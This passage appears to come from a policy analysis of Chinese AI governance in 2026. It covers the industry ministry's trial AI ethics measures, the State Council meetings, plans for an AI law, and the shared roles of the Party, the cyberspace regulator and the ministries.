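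The leadership has probably not dropped the commission's reform agenda. Mu Hong, who has served as executive deputy head of the commission's office, wrote after the Central Committee's October 2025 meeting that the committee's proposals for the next five-year plan continue the July 2024 reforms. His statement does not show who now approves the documents.

### The industry ministry's AI ethics measures

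The 2023 Ethics Review Measures allow ministries to write more detailed rules for their own fields, which take priority as long as they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures. The industry ministry used this power for AI, publishing draft rules for comment on 7 August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) lists eleven bodies as the draft's authors.

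The measures are now final, though still labelled a trial. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 20 March 2026 with immediate effect, and the ministry published them in early April. The other nine are the planning agency, the ministries of education, science and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the central bank, the cyberspace regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. The education ministry joined after the draft stage, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out.

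The final text sets out seven principles. The first five are those of the 2022 Ethics Opinions, and the other two are privacy and security, and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy. The draft had also included respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability. Reviewers look at six matters:

- whether the work has scientific and social value that justifies its risks
- whether the choice of training data and the design prevent bias and the exploitation of workers or users by algorithms
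- whether the system is robust and its users can intervene in its operation
- whether the developer discloses how the system works and what its risks are
- whether logs make it possible to trace responsibility
- whether private data is protected

The draft required developers to assess risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final version covers potential risks from its expected applications and no longer mentions misuse or abuse, although it adds a requirement to monitor risks and give early warning. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant who leaves it out has not clearly broken the rule.

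Local authorities and ministries can also set up service centres that review projects for organisations without a capable committee. A centre may also carry out the second expert review, but not for a project it has already reviewed. The draft's article on the centres did not include this restriction.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) makes the measures sound stricter than they are. It says that every university, institute and company that develops AI must set up an ethics committee, and that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm with the government. The committee requirement follows the 2023 rule and applies only where the research is ethically sensitive. The measures do not require proof of ethics review for registration. Instead, they let a high-risk project skip the second expert review if it already needs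 registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process considers ethics. The industry ministry presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

The list of AI activities that need a second expert review has the same three entries as in 2023. The industry and science ministries now draw it up with other departments, whereas in 2023 the science ministry alone published it. Article 29 keeps the science ministry in charge of overall guidance on research ethics and makes the industry ministry, with other departments, responsible for AI ethics. The industry ministry also leads on interpreting the measures. The Ethics Committee, which has a subcommittee for AI, does not appear in the text.

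The industry ministry has since begun to implement the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry had started a pilot in provinces with national zones for AI innovation. The stated concerns included algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. The industry ministry has therefore become the leading body for the daily administration of AI ethics, within a system the science ministry still coordinates.

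It is harder to tell which Party body, if any, backed the AI measures. The notice, as translated in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), issues them for implementation and names no approving body. The English is rough, but a translator is unlikely to have dropped a whole clause about a Party commission. The industry ministry's explanation does not mention one either. It traces the measures to the 2022 Ethics Opinions, the 2023 Ethics Review Measures and the Central Committee's decision of July 2024.

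The simplest explanation is that the measures needed no new approval because they apply the 2023 rules, which the Science and Technology Commission had already agreed to. A Party body may also have cleared the text and the ministries chose not to mention it. Two of the ten issuers serve as offices of Party commissions, the science ministry for the Science and Technology Commission and the cyberspace regulator for the cyberspace commission. Either commission could have influenced the text through its own staff without the notice mentioning it.

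## Who steers AI governance

Ethics review is one part of how China governs AI. A company that develops a chatbot may need an ethics committee to approve the research. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, rules from 2023 also require the company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator. Other agencies pay for computing power, watch for foreign spies or negotiate with other governments. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that many observers call this approach "vertical", in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" one. A vertical system has separate rules for particular uses of AI instead of one law for all of them, so several agencies share the work.

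| Body | Main role in AI governance | Recent act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politburo | Sets the overall direction | Study session on AI, 25 April 2025 |
| State Council | Runs government-wide programmes and sends bills to the legislature | Meetings of 29 June and 16 October 2026 |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and its office, the cyberspace regulator | Regulate AI services for the public and the content they produce | Labelling rules for AI-generated content, March 2025 |
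| Planning agency | Coordinates the use of AI across the economy | Statement on AI legislation, 3 November 2026 |
| Industry ministry | Supports the AI industry and administers AI ethics rules | AI ethics measures, 20 March 2026 |
| Ministry of State Security | Counters espionage and hostile uses of AI | Minister's article on AI risks, September 2026 |

### Direction from the Party leadership

At a Politburo study session, members hear a lecture from an expert and Xi gives a speech. In his April 2025 speech, he called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines for AI, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

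The Party had already committed to overseeing AI safety in July 2024, in the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), which contains the 300 reforms. Bit Wise, a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts four mentions of AI in it. They concern strategic industries, the management of generative AI, international cooperation and, most importantly here, a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the clearest sign yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

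The promise is hard to interpret because the Chinese word for safety (安全) also means security, and the Central Committee did not define "AI safety". The promise is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, in a passage on disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety, so the term could cover anything from cyberattacks to faulty products.

The resolution sets 2029 as the deadline for all its reforms. It does not name a body to build the AI oversight system and has only a general instruction to "designate competent departments" for each reform. The plan that the Deepening Reform Commission approved in August 2024 may name one, but it appears to be unpublished.

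The Central Committee's resolution lists AI safety and research ethics as separate tasks, which is a weak sign that the body in charge of one need not be in charge of the other. The resolution puts generative AI under cyberspace governance, which is the cyberspace regulator's field, and AI safety under public security. Research ethics appears elsewhere, in a sentence about how to evaluate scientists.

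On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The passage on AI, quoted in National Business Daily (2026), is mostly about cars, phones, robots, computing power and data. It ends by repeating Xi's April 2025 call for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but does not name a body to run them.

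### The State Council's two meetings

The State Council's executive meeting, a regular gathering of the premier and other senior government members, discussed AI twice in 2026. On 29 June it heard a report on the development of AI. According to Xinhua, the meeting called for better rules on research ethics, testing and certification, and for safety supervision that adapts as the technology changes and varies with the type and level of AI system. It also called for very large computing clusters, better data and faster commercial use.

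The 16 October meeting, chaired by Premier Li Qiang, heard about progress on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's August 2025 opinions on the programme had named the planning agency as its coordinator. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) mentions risk assessment and measures tailored to each industry. Xinhua's Chinese report adds that these measures should also vary by level and category, as the June meeting had asked. The October reports do not mention ethics or certification.

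Neither meeting publicly gave a task to a particular ministry, and Xinhua did not mention the Science and Technology Commission or the Deepening Reform Commission in its reports. The 2023 reform had moved the Ethics Committee from the State Council's side to the Party's, but at the June meeting three years later, the State Council was still giving instructions on research ethics. This need not conflict with the Science and Technology Commission's authority, since the ministries that write the ethics rules belong to the State Council.

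### Plans for an AI law

China has no national law specifically on AI. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan did not. In March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up research on AI legislation that year, Caixin reports. On 31 July, a spokesperson for the planning agency said it would speed up work on an "AI Law", according to the technology news site IT Home (2026).

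Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, said on 3 November that China would speed up a basic, comprehensive law on AI, according to Caixin. More specific legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that the government plans transition periods to make compliance easier, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out new products under supervision. Developers and operators would have to do more to manage risks and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. These plans go well beyond the ethics measures, which mainly concern the approval of research projects.

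The planning agency cannot pass a law itself. At its October meeting, the State Council approved in principle changes to the laws on teachers and on pricing, and sent them to the national legislature's standing committee. An AI law would probably take the same route, but the October agenda included no AI bill. The Party would also be involved, because the July 2024 resolution describes a legislative system in which Party committees lead, people's congresses play the main role and government departments provide support. The November statement is therefore good evidence that the government wants a law, but not of who will decide its contents.

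### The agencies that make and apply the rules

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is a Party coordinating body. Its office also acts as the national internet regulator, under the name Cyberspace Administration of China. The office and six other agencies issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. In March 2025 it joined the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator in issuing rules on labelling AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, services have had to include hidden labels in the file's metadata and, in many cases, add visible labels to the content.

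The regulator is a single organisation with two names, which makes it hard to tell who made a decision. When it publishes a rule under its state name, the commission's leaders may have discussed the text, or the office may have handled it alone. Because of this structure, the regulator is also more closely tied to its Party commission than the science ministry is.

The industry ministry both promotes and supervises AI companies. In October 2026, seven months after issuing the ethics measures, it reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a number of projects, according to a Caixin headline. Its role in promoting these companies gives the ministry a reason to keep ethics review light.

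The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, focuses more on threats. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises an article by the minister, Chen Yixin, in a magazine that the cyberspace regulator publishes. Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He warned that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, and that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. He also listed espionage, data protection and military affairs among the areas that AI affects. The article suggests that the ministry wants a say in AI policy, but Chen did not announce that such a system would be created.

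### The Deepening Reform Commission's record on AI

On 19 March 2019, the Deepening Reform Commission approved guidance on integrating AI with the "real economy", meaning industry and other business outside finance. Less than five months earlier, the Politburo had held its first study session on AI, at which Xi called faster development of the technology a strategic question for China, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). The commission treated AI as a matter of economic reform, and its readout was about market demand, industrial applications and incentives for companies.

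This appears to be the only document on the commission's published agendas with AI in its title. In June 2020 the commission approved a document on information technology in manufacturing, and in June 2022 it approved one on the use of data in the economy. Those two documents and the 2022 Ethics Opinions matter for AI but are not mainly about it. None of the six agendas published since the 2023 reform lists a document on AI.

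The commission may have considered the opinions of October 2026 before the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued them. Documents that the commission has passed usually take this form, but other central documents take it too, and no readout links these opinions to the commission. The commission's public record on AI therefore covers economic policy and research ethics, but not the safety supervision that the Central Committee promised in 2024.

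### A leading role for the Science and Technology Commission?

The Science and Technology Commission may now lead on AI, out of public view. Its mandate covers major strategies and policies for science, which would include AI. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, often speaks about AI. In July 2026 he urged China's leading scientists to use it in research. In September he told the Eastern Economic Forum in Russia that it was essential to keep AI under human control, according to Sputnik (2026). On 13 October he discussed AI governance with foreign executives and other advisers to Tsinghua University's business school, and invited them to support a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

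These speeches are weak evidence for the commission's role because Ding also holds senior government and Party posts. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) identifies him as vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, as does Xinhua's Chinese-language coverage. He may have been speaking for the government, particularly since he was addressing foreigners.

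The missing title is also weak evidence against the commission, because Xinhua evidently leaves it out even when Ding speaks about the commission's own field. Xinhua called Ding the commission's director when he spoke to scientists in June 2024, but used only his other two titles when he gave a similar speech, almost entirely about science policy, in July 2026.

There appears to be no public report of a commission decision specifically about AI, though the commission agreed to the 2023 Ethics Review Measures, which cover AI among other fields. The commission is more secretive than the State Council, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence of inactivity, but its secrecy is not evidence that it leads AI governance. It is more likely to influence the choice and funding of AI research, which is closer to its core mandate than rules for AI products.

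### The cyberspace regulator and the State Council

The published rules suggest instead that the cyberspace regulator and the State Council lead. The regulator wrote the main rules for public AI services and has direct power over companies because they must register with it. The State Council launched AI Plus, reviewed AI policy twice in less than four months and controls the usual route for a bill. The July 2024 resolution also supports this view, since it deals with generative AI under the heading of cyberspace.

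This reading explains most of what companies have to do, but it may give too much weight to the bodies that publish the most. The State Council reports on its meetings within hours, while the Science and Technology Commission does not report on its meetings at all. Outsiders who count public acts will therefore always find the State Council more active.

The reading also groups together two bodies with different superiors. The regulator's parent is a Party commission under Cai Qi, while the ministries answer to Premier Li Qiang. Neither side seems able to manage AI alone. The regulator needed other agencies to co-sign its rules, and it was one of the ten bodies behind the industry ministry's ethics measures. The public statements about an AI law in 2026 came from the justice minister and the planning agency. The agency also took up international safety when Wang called for shared standards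 and better coordination on vulnerabilities and risk warnings (Sina Finance, 2026).

### Xi and the Politburo

Another possibility is that Xi and the Politburo settle the main questions and the other bodies coordinate the work. The order of events gives this view some support. The Deepening Reform Commission's AI guidance followed the Politburo's 2018 session, and the AI Plus opinions came four months after the 2025 session. Cheung's account of science policy, in which the Politburo Standing Committee approves the top-level strategies, is also some evidence for it.

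The evidence is better in foreign policy. Hsiao (2026), in *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance*, reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi announced measures for developing countries and endorsed a new intergovernmental body based in the city. In September, according to ifeng, the Chinese and American leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, an agreement no ministry could have made on its own authority.

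Xi's role in domestic AI governance is easy to overestimate because state media credit him with nearly every success. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes an orderly progression from top-level design to detailed implementation. Ideas can also come from lower levels, as the science ministry's five ethical principles did in 2021. Xi's request for monitoring, warning and emergency systems may likewise have come from officials who wanted his support.

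The leadership's instructions are also too general to settle many practical questions. A call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI does not determine which systems need a second review, or whether a developer must consider misuse. The industry ministry and its partners decided the question of misuse when they removed it from the final ethics measures. That edit is better evidence of how strict Chinese AI policy is than the Politburo's statements are.

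The evidence best supports a combination of the last two readings, in which the Party leadership sets priorities and handles the largest international questions, while the cyberspace regulator and the State Council's agencies make most of the rules. There is much less evidence that the Science and Technology Commission leads on AI outside research.

It is less clear who decides when the agencies disagree. For example, Chen wants tighter control of AI risks, while the planning agency has promised to make compliance easier for companies. Li Qiang could settle a dispute between ministries, but the cyberspace regulator belongs to Cai's commission and the science ministry serves Ding's. All three sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, so a serious dispute between their organisations would probably go to that committee or to Xi.
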